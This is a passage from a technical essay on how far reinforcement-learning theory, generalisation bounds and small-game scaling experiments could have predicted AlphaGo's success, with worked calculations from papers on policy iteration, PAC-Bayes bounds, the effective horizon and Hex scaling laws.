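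The bound is so loose because errors can build up both over moves and over rounds of training. A player misled by the estimates may lose up to 2γδ on every move, and over the roughly 100 moves that effectively count, this adds up to 1.98. One round of policy improvement can therefore make the policy worse by nearly the whole range of values. The damage from earlier rounds fades by only 1% a round, which multiplies the total by another 100.

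Nobody can improve the bound for problems in general, because at least one problem reaches it. In Scherrer and Lesner's example, the states form a numbered row, and the best policy is always to move down the row, which incurs no penalty. In each round, errors fall on two states and make a heavily penalised choice in one of them look as good as the best choice. The errors then move one place up the row in the next round. The penalties have to add up to 198, so this could not happen in a game where values stay between −1 and 1. There is also no obvious reason why a neural network's errors would move in step with the algorithm like this. Scherrer and Lesner note that people commonly believe the bound is too pessimistic in practice, but the theorem doesn't show by how much for Go.

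Scherrer and Lesner also show that cycling through all the policies found so far, instead of using only the latest, removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound. In the example, the bound falls to 1.98, just below the maximum of 2.

### Two players and self-play

These results assume a single player, fixed rules, and rewards that count for less the later they come. AlphaGo did not discount later wins. With γ = 0.99, a win 150 moves away would count only 0.22 times as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 1 the formula divides by zero.

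A second player makes a bigger difference, because in self-play the opponent changes whenever the learner does. If the opponent never changed, it could be treated as part of the world, and the one-player theorem would apply. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives the changing opponent as the reason one-player proofs do not carry over directly. A program might repeatedly learn to beat its previous version and still end up losing to the version it started from, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

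Game theorists knew about this problem long before AlphaGo. The adaptation of policy iteration that needs the least computation updates both players together in every round, but Van der Wal showed in 1978 that it does not always converge. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) describes the classic counterexample, a two-state game in which the values go back and forth without settling. A version from 1966 does converge, but it requires solving a complete one-player problem in every round. For Go, that would mean finding a perfect reply to the current player, which is about as hard as the original task.

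*Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) extends one-player error bounds for approximate values to two-player games, but the bounds are just as loose there. Policy iteration with both players learning at once remained harder to analyze. In *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Winnicki and Srikant (2023) proved that this method converges quickly if the players look several moves ahead when they update. The result is encouraging for AlphaGo Zero, whose training used search at that step. But the proof came six years after the program, and it guarantees perfect play only if the values have no approximation errors.

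*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a guarantee for AlphaGo Zero's method. They studied a program that repeatedly explores positions, uses tree search to improve its estimates of their values, and trains a model to extend the improvement to other positions. To make the mathematics manageable, they had the program explore at random and replaced the neural network with a nearest-neighbour method, which judges a new position by the most similar ones already seen. If *d* numbers describe a position, the program estimates every position's value to within ε after about 1/ε^(*d*+4) steps. They also proved that no method can guarantee this in fewer than about 1/ε^(*d*+2) steps.

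Go does not quite fit the theorem, which assumes that positions vary continuously. If one nevertheless counts each of the 361 points as one number and asks for an accuracy of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour method needs around 10^365 steps and the best possible method around 10^363. Even the best possible method needs so many because the theorem has to cover games in which the value of one position gives almost no information about any position that isn't very close to it. A neural network can do better only if Go has more regularity than those games.

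### The worst case for learning by trial

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, consider a learner that repeatedly plays a one-player game without chance events and does not know the rules. Each attempt lasts *T* steps, with *A* possible actions at each step. In the worst case, any learner needs about *T* × (*A*^*T*)/2 steps in total to have an even chance of finding the best way to act.

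In the problem behind this number, exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. A failed attempt rules out one sequence and gives no other information, so the learner has to try about half of all *A*^*T* sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one. With *A* = 250 and *T* = 150, *A*^*T* is about 10^360, and the learner needs roughly 4 × 10^361 steps. At AlphaGo's rate of a million self-play games a day, this would take more than 10^350 days.

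Go is very different from this needle-in-a-haystack problem. Every game has a winner, so even two players who move at random get a useful result each time. Many sequences of moves win, and learning to capture a group of stones in one game helps a player capture similar groups in others. AlphaGo also knew the rules and only had to play better than Lee Sedol, not perfectly. Each of these facts makes the problem easier, but the theorem uses only *A* and *T*, so it gives the same answer for Go as for a combination lock with the same two values.

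Laidlaw and colleagues write that exponential worst cases of this kind do not predict how learning programs perform in practice, and their paper tests alternatives. The count should not be read as a forecast, but it does show that no learner can be efficient on every problem, so any explanation of AlphaGo's success has to use some fact about Go.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) offers an explanation of why search helps a neural network so much. It starts from the Bellman equation, in which a position's value under perfect play equals the best move's immediate reward plus the value of the position that follows. A program that knew these values for every position could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, had only a neural network's approximation of them.

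Bertsekas shows that looking one move ahead with approximate values amounts to one step of Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations that are too hard to solve directly. The method replaces the curve with its tangent line at the current guess, solves that easier problem, and takes the answer as its next guess. Here the current guess is the set of approximate values, and the improved answer is how well the program actually plays. Close to the solution, the new error is proportional to the square of the old one, so a small error becomes much smaller.

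He illustrates this with a simple control problem. With all its constants set to 1, the task is to bring a number *x* to zero by adding some number *u* to it at each step, at a cost of *x*² + *u*² per step. The lowest possible total cost is 1.618 times the square of the starting number. Suppose the program uses an estimate of 1.0 for this multiplier, which is too low by 0.618. If it looks one step ahead using that estimate, the multiplier it actually achieves is 1.667, which is 0.049 above the minimum. If it looks two steps ahead, the excess is 0.001.

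Newton's method can also fail if the first guess is too far off. A program that sets future cost to zero and looks one step ahead will never act, so its cost grows without limit. If it looks two steps ahead, its cost is only 1.667. In general, a longer lookahead lets the method work from a wider range of first guesses.

This fits what happened with AlphaZero, whose network played much worse by itself than with search. It also partly resolves the puzzle about the bound of 198, since that bound grows in direct proportion to the error, while the Newton step squares the error. But the squaring holds only within some range of the correct values, and nobody knows how wide that range is for Go. Bertsekas notes that this account would fit AlphaZero more closely if its opponent were fixed and predictable.

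He goes further and argues that the step taken during play matters most and training is secondary. That may be right for chess, where long lookahead had produced champions before neural networks. It is harder to accept for Go, because the leading programs already had deep tree searches during the slowdown of 2012–2015, which ended only when neural networks were added.

Much of this theory was available before AlphaGo. Researchers had linked policy iteration to Newton's method by the 1970s, and in the 1990s the backgammon program TD-Gammon combined a trained network with lookahead. From this work, a careful reader in 2014 could have made the correct and useful prediction that search would make a fairly good Go network much stronger. But the prediction depends on the network being good enough to start with, and whether it would be can't be derived from the equations.

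### Search as a compromise with the network

The other explanation concerns the rule itself. DeepMind's engineers had devised AlphaGo's exploration bonus by hand, only loosely following the slot-machine theory. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The problem is to choose a probability for each move so as to maximise

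(expected value according to the search) − λ × (distance from the policy network's probabilities).

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its weight, λ, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N* as the search goes on, so the search starts close to the network's preferences and relies more and more on its own results. Grill and colleagues proved that each new try goes to the move that brings the shares of tries as close to this compromise as one try can. UCT solves a similar problem with a different measure of distance.

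If the best compromise stayed fixed during the search, each move's share of the tries would be within (*A* − 1)/(*A* + *N*) of its share in the compromise, where *A* is the number of legal moves and *N* is the number of tries. With 250 moves and 10,000 tries, that is 0.02. With 50 tries it is 0.83, so the search could be almost completely wrong. Grill and colleagues reasoned that a program with few tries should do better if it computed the compromise exactly instead of counting tries. They built one, and it reliably beat the original on Atari video games and simulated control tasks, especially with few tries.

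The theory led to an improvement that worked, which is better evidence for it than an explanation of a known success would be. UCT's analysis had never led to anything comparable for AlphaGo's rule. But the theory predicted only which of two search rules would do better with the same network. It takes the network's probabilities and the estimated values as given, so the derivation would be just as valid for a program that played Go terribly.

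So neither explanation would have let a theorist predict in 2014 that a program would beat Lee Sedol. Both assume a network that already evaluates positions well enough to be worth improving, and nobody had yet shown that a network could evaluate who was winning a game of Go. To predict that one could, a theorist would have needed a result on how well a network trained on 30 million positions evaluates positions it has never seen.

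## What theorems say about generalisation from training data

DeepMind had no theorem that predicted how well its value network would generalise, so the team had to measure it. The first attempt, trained on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players, failed. The 2016 *Nature* paper by Silver, Hassabis and their colleagues gives the network's average squared error as 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones, a clear sign that it had memorised games.

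Each game supplied about 180 positions with the same result, so the network had only 160,000 results to learn from. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) attributes the overfitting to the shortage of human games. When DeepMind instead used 30 million self-play games, taking one position from each, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

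The AlphaGo team had no theorem for calculating how many games it would need. Trial and error was practical, since the final training run took one week on 50 graphics chips, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Wu and colleagues also generated 30 million self-play games when they built their own value network in Taiwan.

### Bounds based on capacity

A generalisation bound is a proved limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds depend on the model's capacity, roughly the number of different rules it could have learned.

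The reasoning starts with a single rule that someone has chosen before looking at the data. Suppose the rule's error on each example lies between 0 and 1, and there are *m* independent examples. The chance that the rule looks better on those examples than it really is, by *t* or more, is at most *e*^(−2*mt*²). With 1,000 examples and *t* = 0.1, that is about two in a billion. But training picks the best of many rules, and one of them may look good by luck. With *N* rules to choose from, the chance that at least one looks too good by *t* is at most *N* times as large. Setting this chance to a small number δ and solving for *t* gives

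*t* = √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / (2*m*)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by at most *t*.

For a neural network, *N* is enormous. AlphaGo's value network had roughly 4 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At 32 bits each, they can take 2^128,000,000 combinations of values. If each human game counts as one example, the 160,000 games give *t* ≈ 17, and the 30 million self-play games give *t* ≈ 1.2. Since the error can't exceed 1, both bounds are vacuous, meaning they rule nothing out. The bound improved when the network improved, but DeepMind could not have used it to predict that 30 million games would be enough. Bringing *t* down to 0.05 would take about 18 billion games, or nearly fifty years at a million games a day.

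Other measures of capacity use the size of the weights instead of their number. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a bound of this kind for a network that misclassified 5.84% of new images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The upper bound on the error was 3.8 × 10^21%. It was this large partly because the usual training method keeps increasing the size of the weights. Bazinet and colleagues also cite work in which some of these measures were worse for networks that generalised better.

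### Networks that can memorise anything

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) explains why this approach has such trouble. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues replaced every label on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10 with a random one, then trained standard image-recognition networks on the result. The networks learned practically all the random labels but classified only about 10% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. When the team trained one of the same networks on the true labels, it classified about 86% of new images correctly, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

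If a bound depends only on the network's design, the number of examples and the training error, it must also hold for the random labels. With those labels, the network made almost no errors in training but got 90% of new images wrong, so the bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points. All three inputs are the same with the true labels, so the bound must allow the same gap there, although the actual gap was about 14 points. This is true however the bound measures the design's capacity.

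A bound might still work if it used the weights that training produced, since these differ between the two cases. But most bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every network in some set at once. The smallest set a bound could use contains only the networks that training is likely to produce, and in 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave an example in which even that set is too large to give a useful bound.

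They trained a very wide network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a space of many dimensions, and it did well on new points. Then they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label. The network got these moved points wrong, yet they form a sample as likely to come up as the original one. The set contains a network that is wrong about that whole sample and right about nearly everything else. A bound that covers the whole set must therefore allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points, even though the network generalises well.

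The spheres are artificial, and the paper's title claims only that uniform convergence *may be unable* to explain generalisation. The result also does not rule out bounds on a simplified copy of a network, because simplifying may remove quirks the network learned from its particular training points.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that all learning methods do equally well on inputs outside the training data when their performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. This result, called the no-free-lunch theorem, can look like a more general objection.

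For example, suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no", and training reveals six of the labels. The other two inputs can be labelled in four ways, and each input is "yes" in two of those cases and "no" in the other two. Any method of predicting these two labels, including a neural network, will therefore be right half the time on average across the four cases, the same as tossing a coin.

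The theorem gives every labelling the same weight, and nearly all labellings have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than a plain list of the labels, because there are too few short descriptions. Under this equal weighting, random labels like Zhang's are typical. If Go were like this, knowing who wins from a position would give no clue about who wins after an irrelevant stone moves one point to the left. The labels of real Go positions and photographs do have patterns.

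The theorem therefore allows success on real data but rules out any proof of success that uses no facts about the problem, much as the combination-lock example did for learning by trial. It is also consistent with the generalisation bounds, which hold for every labelling. The bounds limit the gap between a rule's error on training data and its error on new data, but they don't guarantee that training will find a rule that fits. If the labels have no pattern, a simple rule won't fit them, and the bounds can't guarantee low error on new data.

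### Counting bits

A model with a short description can't have memorised much. Suppose coin flips decide 10,000 yes-or-no labels. A rule fixed beforehand matches all of them with probability 2^−10,000. There are 2^1,000 possible 1,000-bit descriptions, so the chance that at least one of these rules matches all the labels is at most 2^−9,000. If a 1,000-bit rule fits the labels, they almost certainly didn't come from coin flips, and the rule captures a real pattern.

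This is the capacity argument again, except that it charges each model for its own length. The network may have billions of weights while it is learning, as long as the final result has a short description. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a bound for language models that learn by answering questions, or prompts, while a program checks the answers. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, there are *m* training prompts, the model gives *n* answers to each, and its description takes *C* bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward on new prompts falls below the average on the training prompts by at most

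(1 + 1/√*n*) × √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*m*)).

The main term, *C* ln 2, is the logarithm of 2^*C*, the number of descriptions of length *C*. The term 2 ln *C* is needed because the length is not fixed in advance. The factor at the front accounts for chance variation in the model's answers, and it approaches 1 as the number of answers per prompt grows.

With 10,000 prompts, many answers per prompt and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the three terms for a 1,000-bit description are 693, 14 and 4, which add up to 711. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0355, and the square root is about 0.19. If the model averages 0.80 on the training prompts, it will average at least 0.61 on new ones.

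If the description instead takes 16 million bits, enough for a million weights at 16 bits each, the gap grows to about 23.5. The same score of 0.80 then guarantees only an average reward of at least −22.7, which is vacuous because rewards can't be negative. Getting the gap back to 0.19 would take about 156 million prompts, even though a million weights is very few for a language model.

### Making a network short enough

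Most of those bits may be unnecessary, because a network often works just as well when its weights are changed slightly. If any value between 0.3 and 0.4 works equally well for a weight, a few bits are enough to specify it.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea in 2017 to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for a modern network with many more weights than training examples. They replaced the single network with a cloud of similar networks, picking one at random for each prediction, and adjusted the cloud to be as wide as possible while remaining accurate. The relevant theory is called PAC-Bayes. It compares two clouds, *P*, which the researcher fixes before seeing the data, and *Q*, which comes out of training. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues give, for errors between 0 and 1, the average error of *Q* on new data exceeds its average error on the *m* training examples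 by at most

√((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / (2*m*)).

KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far training has moved the cloud from its starting point, and plays the same role as *C* ln 2 in the other formula. It is small for a wide cloud that overlaps heavily with *P* and very large for a single exact setting of the weights.

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with about 470,000 weights on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They proved that its error was at most about 16%, and the measured error was about 3%. For a similar network trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%. Unlike the capacity bounds, theirs differed between a network that had learned something and one that had only memorised its training data.

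Nine years later, Zhu and colleagues worked with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and counted only the bits needed to describe how further training changed the model. First they trained a "teacher" version with plenty of freedom to change. Then they trained a "student" to imitate it, allowing only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, and rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. Describing the whole change then took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte.

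They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and the writing of database queries. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The proved minimum accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy, but higher than the original model's accuracy in all four subjects. The largest improvement was in database queries, where the original model was right 4% of the time and the student 64%, with a proved minimum of 56%. Training the small student without a teacher to imitate lowered the proved minimum by 15% on average.

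It is impressive that so much improvement fits into so few bits, but the gap of 6–11 points between the proved minimum and the measured accuracy is less of an achievement, because it follows from the formula and the size of the datasets. For mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 prompts, the formula gives 8.6 points. Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy on only 4,096 of those prompts, which adds 2.2 points, for about 11 in total. For database queries, with 2.5 million prompts, the same calculation gives 6. A less accurate student with an equally short description would have had the same gap.

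The bits also leave out any information already in the original model. The proof allows this only if the model is independent of the training prompts. But much of the data was public before Qwen3.5's release, so the model may already have memorised some of the answers, and the formula would not count them. The large improvements make this less of a concern for database queries, since the original model would probably have scored more than 4% if it had memorised the answers.

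### The competition from a simple test

Testing a finished model on examples it has never seen also gives a guarantee, usually a tighter one. The model was not fitted to those examples, so there is only one rule to consider and *N* = 1 in the first formula. With 10,000 unused prompts and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012, compared with 0.19 for a 1,000-bit model with as many training prompts. The test works for a model of any size, without compression.

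Zhu and colleagues could easily have done this. Each of their training runs used 64 prompts per step for 200 steps, so at most 12,800 of the hundreds of thousands available. Testing on 4,096 of the unused prompts would have given a guarantee within about 2 points of the measured accuracy, and it would have worked for the more accurate teacher too.

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) used a second network to break the internal activity of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B into recognisable features, then counted how many each model used. Their bound depends on this number, around 10,000, instead of on the roughly billion weights, and it becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 test sequences. They acknowledge that a standard bound based on the finished model's test results would be numerically tighter, but argue that it would give no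 insight into why the model generalises.

A test can show that AlphaGo's second value network generalised and the first did not, but it doesn't explain why. One possible reason, suggested by a bound based on description length, is that the second network learned something simpler than a list of results. Some researchers go further and argue that such bounds already explain deep learning. Both claims need care, because the bound shows only that a short description is enough for generalisation, and a network with no known short description may also generalise, perhaps for another reason.

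### Certificates for the network people actually use

A compressed student is a different model from its teacher, so a guarantee for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. Bazinet and colleagues use the fact that if two models give the same answer on all but 5% of inputs, their error rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. They prove an error bound for a simple stand-in and measure how often it disagrees with the real network on unlabelled data. Adding the two, plus a small allowance for chance variation in the sample, gives a bound for the real network.

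They tried several kinds of stand-in on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the results with two bounds that apply directly to the original network.

| How Bazinet and colleagues bounded the error | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound from the size of its weights | 314 million % | 3.8 × 10^21 % |
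| Bound from dividing the inputs into regions | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Stand-in with a short description | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Cloud of stand-ins (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Stand-in trained on a random part of the data, tested on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |

The last row, which applies the simple test to the stand-in, is best on both collections. In the short-description row, the guarantee for the photographs also comes mostly from testing an already trained network on images it had not seen. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the stand-in on half of the training images without counting any bits, then described only what it learned afterwards, in about 30 bytes. They note that this later training improved it only marginally, if at all.

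The row about regions tests a method from Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. The method aims to give a guarantee for the network exactly as trained, rather than a stand-in. It divides all possible inputs into regions and calculates a penalty from how the training examples are spread over them. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, they report an upper limit of 30% on the error of a large network whose measured error was 20%. That is far better than the limit in Bazinet's table, where guessing would give an error of about 90%, though the much larger dataset may account for some of the difference.

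The random-label experiment reveals a more serious problem. The penalty that Than and Phan calculate depends on the photographs, the regions and the chosen confidence, but not on the network. It would be the same for a network that had memorised random labels for all 1.2 million photographs. That network would make no errors in training, so the formula would give it an even lower limit than 30%, although it would be wrong about nearly every new photograph. So the formula, as stated, can't be right for the photographs a network was trained on. It might still give a valid limit on photographs that the researchers had set aside, but then a simple test would be enough.

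### Why a certificate is not a forecast

All of these bounds can be calculated only after training, because the formula uses the finished model's training score and length in bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say this about their own method, which they contrast with attempts to predict generalisation from a network's starting state.

In 2014, a forecaster could instead have used the formula to reason that if a network with a short enough description could fit the results of enough separate Go games, it would judge new positions nearly as well as old ones. That would have been correct, and it would have given DeepMind a reason not to take 180 positions from each game. But the formula assumes that the network fits the results, and it was doubtful whether any network of a practical size could do that except by memorising them.

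It also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Zhu and colleagues tested their students on one another's subjects, using labelled examples from the new subject to calculate new bounds. The student trained on mathematics had a proved minimum accuracy in general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy, while the student trained on database queries had a proved minimum in mathematics 4 points below the original model's. Zhu and colleagues could not have predicted this difference from the original bounds and needed new test results to find it.

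For AlphaGo, the assumption fails when the program plays an opponent. The value network learned from self-play positions, and its error of 0.234 is an average over other self-play positions. Against Lee Sedol, it had to evaluate positions that arose from his moves and from AlphaGo's own search. The search also favours moves with high estimates, so it tends to lead to positions that the network overrates. The average error over self-play games can be small even if the estimates for those positions are badly wrong, but the bounds for learning by self-play require a limit on the worst error in any position. The two kinds of theorem therefore don't combine to give a guarantee for the whole program, and DeepMind could find out how well the network and the search worked together only by having the program play games.

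## Controlled experiments on game-playing and reinforcement learning

Researchers can also test the theories on games small enough to solve completely. For each game, they can calculate what a theorem predicts, train a program to play, and compare the result with the prediction.

### Where deep reinforcement learning works

Deep reinforcement learning masters some tasks and fails completely at others, and a useful theory would predict which. Laidlaw and colleagues, who proved the worst-case count for learning by trial, tested whether any theory could. Most bounds depend on facts that nobody had worked out for realistic tasks, such as how many different states a game can reach. So the team wrote a program that tabulated every state and the result of every action in 155 games and puzzles. The collection, named BRIDGE, contains 67 Atari video games, 55 levels of newer computer-generated games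 and 33 small grid puzzles. None involves chance, and the team cut some games short so that none lasts more than 200 steps, which kept the tables manageable.

They then trained two popular reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each game for five million steps. PPO found the best possible way to play in 95 of the 155 games, and DQN did in 117.

The team also used the full tables to calculate each action's value under random play, which is the average total reward from taking that action and then acting at random until the end of the game. In 104 of the 155 games, a player who always took the action with the highest value under random play would play perfectly. PPO solved 80 of those 104 games, but only 15 of the other 51.

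Random play reveals the best action surprisingly often because some advantages don't depend on skill. A chess player who is a queen ahead will probably win even if both sides move at random from then on, so random games are enough to show that winning a queen is good.

### The effective horizon

To explain why this makes learning easy, Laidlaw and colleagues devised a simple program called GORP (short for "Greedy Over Random Policy"). To choose its first action, GORP lists every possible sequence of *k* actions. It tries each sequence *m* times, acting at random afterwards until the game ends, and averages the total rewards. It keeps only the first action of the sequence with the best average. Then it restarts the game, plays that action, and chooses the second action in the same way, continuing until the last step.

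If a game has *T* steps with *A* possible actions at each, GORP has *T* actions to choose. For each one it tries *A*^*k* sequences *m* times, and each try takes *T* steps, so the total is *T*² × *A*^*k* × *m*. The effective horizon combines *k* and *m* into one number,

*H* = *k* + log_*A*(*m*),

using whichever *k* and *m* give the lowest total while leaving GORP at least an even chance of finding perfect play. The total is then *T*² × *A*^*H*. Suppose a game has 50 steps and three actions, and GORP needs only *k* = 1 and *m* = 81. Since 81 is 3⁴, *H* is 5 and GORP needs about 600,000 steps. The worst case for a game of that size is about 10^25.

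For a combination lock, *H* is about as large as *T*, as it should be for a hopeless task. If every correct action earns a reward, *H* is small. It stays small even if the player receives all the rewards at the end, because GORP's random tries always run to the end of the game. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the team proved that *H* is at most 10.2, which gives an upper bound of about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

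That estimate is more than a hundred times too high, but the older bounds were mostly much worse. One is the number of random games needed to try every action in every state. Another, the planning window, is the number of steps ahead a player must look for rewards to choose correctly. A third is the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps, which is roughly what it takes to explore everything systematically.

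| Measure | Rank correlation with the steps PPO needed | Typical error (factor) | Correct guesses about whether PPO succeeds | The same for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% | 76% |
| Random games needed to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% | 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% | 85% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% | 86% |

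The effective horizon is clearly the best measure for ranking games by how hard they are for PPO. But in predicting whether DQN will succeed, it is only one percentage point more accurate than two older measures, and always guessing that DQN succeeds would have been right 75% of the time. Every measure's accuracy is also slightly inflated, because the team chose each one's cut-off between success and failure after seeing the results.

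A harder test is to predict the effect of changing a game. The team made 77 versions of the grid puzzles with added intermediate rewards, which often speed up learning. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but much better for DQN, at 0.70. The other bounds don't depend on rewards, so they predicted no change.

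### Adding chance, and what was missing for Go

In a game without chance, a program can play perfectly by memorising one list of actions, so BRIDGE did not test whether a network can generalise to states it has never seen. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added chance by making the games repeat the player's previous action with 25% probability at each step. GORP solved only 26 of these 155 games, because it could no longer return to the same state and try again. The team then built SQIRL, which replaced GORP's averages with a neural network that learned from random play to estimate the values of similar states, and which looked up to five steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 games, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the games that both failed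 to solve.

The agreement suggests that all three programs succeed for much the same reason. The team searched for the best *k* and *m* separately for each game, which helped SQIRL, and they present it as a tool for understanding the other two programs rather than a practical rival. They also proved a limit on how many steps SQIRL needs. The proof assumes that the network generalises well to new states from the same source as its training data, which generalisation bounds had failed to establish in advance. The team justifies the assumption by pointing out that networks usually do generalise well.

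Nobody could have computed the effective horizon of Go in 2014. The largest BRIDGE tables have somewhat more than 100 million states, while Go has about 10^170 positions. The calculation also requires the value of every action under perfect play, which would make a forecast unnecessary. The measure also applies to only one player, so a researcher would first have had to decide how the opponent plays.

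A rough estimate of *H* would not have helped much either, because an error of one changes the number of games GORP needs by a factor of 250. With 250 possible moves per turn and 150 turns, GORP would need about 9 million games if *H* were 2, which would take ten days at AlphaGo's rate of a million self-play games a day. If *H* were 3, it would need 2.3 billion games, which would take more than six years.

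Go programmers did have cruder evidence from Monte Carlo programs, which had become strong amateurs by relying on rough playouts. Their success showed that the results of careless play carry useful information about Go, but it didn't show whether a learning program would get stuck as the Monte Carlo programs did after 2012.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

Another approach is to measure how performance changes as a game gets harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A larger board makes Hex harder without changing the rules. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide, varying network size and training length. The training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

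Jones saved 2,800 versions of these networks at different stages of training and rated them by having them play each other. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 wide, so Jones set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero, and weaker players had negative ratings. On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed flat at first, then rose in a nearly straight line, and levelled off at perfect play. The rising part follows the formula

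rating = 510 × log₁₀(compute) − 430 × width − 4,400.

Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points. Each extra row takes away 430 points, and making up the loss requires 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute. So the compute needed for perfect play grows about sevenfold with each row.

Doubling a program's compute adds about 150 points, which gives it an expected score of 0.70 against a program with half as much. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a lottery in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Perhaps a program's compute gives it a pool of strategies and the program with the best one wins, but Jones treats the similarity as a possible coincidence.

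Jones then fitted the formula to only the smallest boards and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank roughly exponentially with each board added to the fit. This is much closer to what a forecaster would want than anything in the theorems, because a few experiments that used little compute predicted the results of experiments that used more.

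If the trend held up to the width of a Go board, with each added row multiplying the compute needed for perfect play by 7, the ten extra rows would take 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much compute as the 9-wide board. Jones's fastest program needed just under three hours on one graphics card for the 9-wide board, so the 19-wide board would take one card about 97,000 years.

This number is unreliable. It would be 60 million if the true factor per row were 6 instead of 7, and about 1.1 billion if it were 8. Jones's data can't show whether the factor stays the same beyond 9 rows, where MoHex can't provide perfect play for comparison. Jones also warns that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Even if the number is correct, it applies to perfect play, which is a far higher standard than beating people. Programs passed human level on large Hex boards in 2020 using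 far less than 97,000 years of graphics-card time.

Jones also measured how much extra search during a game could make up for less training. A program given ten times as much training could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. For any one network, the gains from more search followed an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off. In his projection for AlphaGo, Brundage had assumed that longer searches would keep helping at the same rate, which is reasonable only in the middle of such a curve.

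### Different games, different slopes

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Pentago has up to 288 moves at each turn and Connect Four at most seven, yet the results were almost identical. In both games, a player's strength, as measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent, grew in proportion to

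(network size)^0.88 with unlimited training, and (compute)^0.55 with the best network size for the budget.

(For Pentago, the first exponent was 0.87.) With ten times as much compute, a program would be expected to score about 0.78 against its rival. In Hex, where the exponent for compute is about 1.3, it would score about 0.95. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so different. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider. A forecaster would therefore have had to measure the exponent on small Go boards, rather than take it from another game, and hope that it stayed the same on larger boards.

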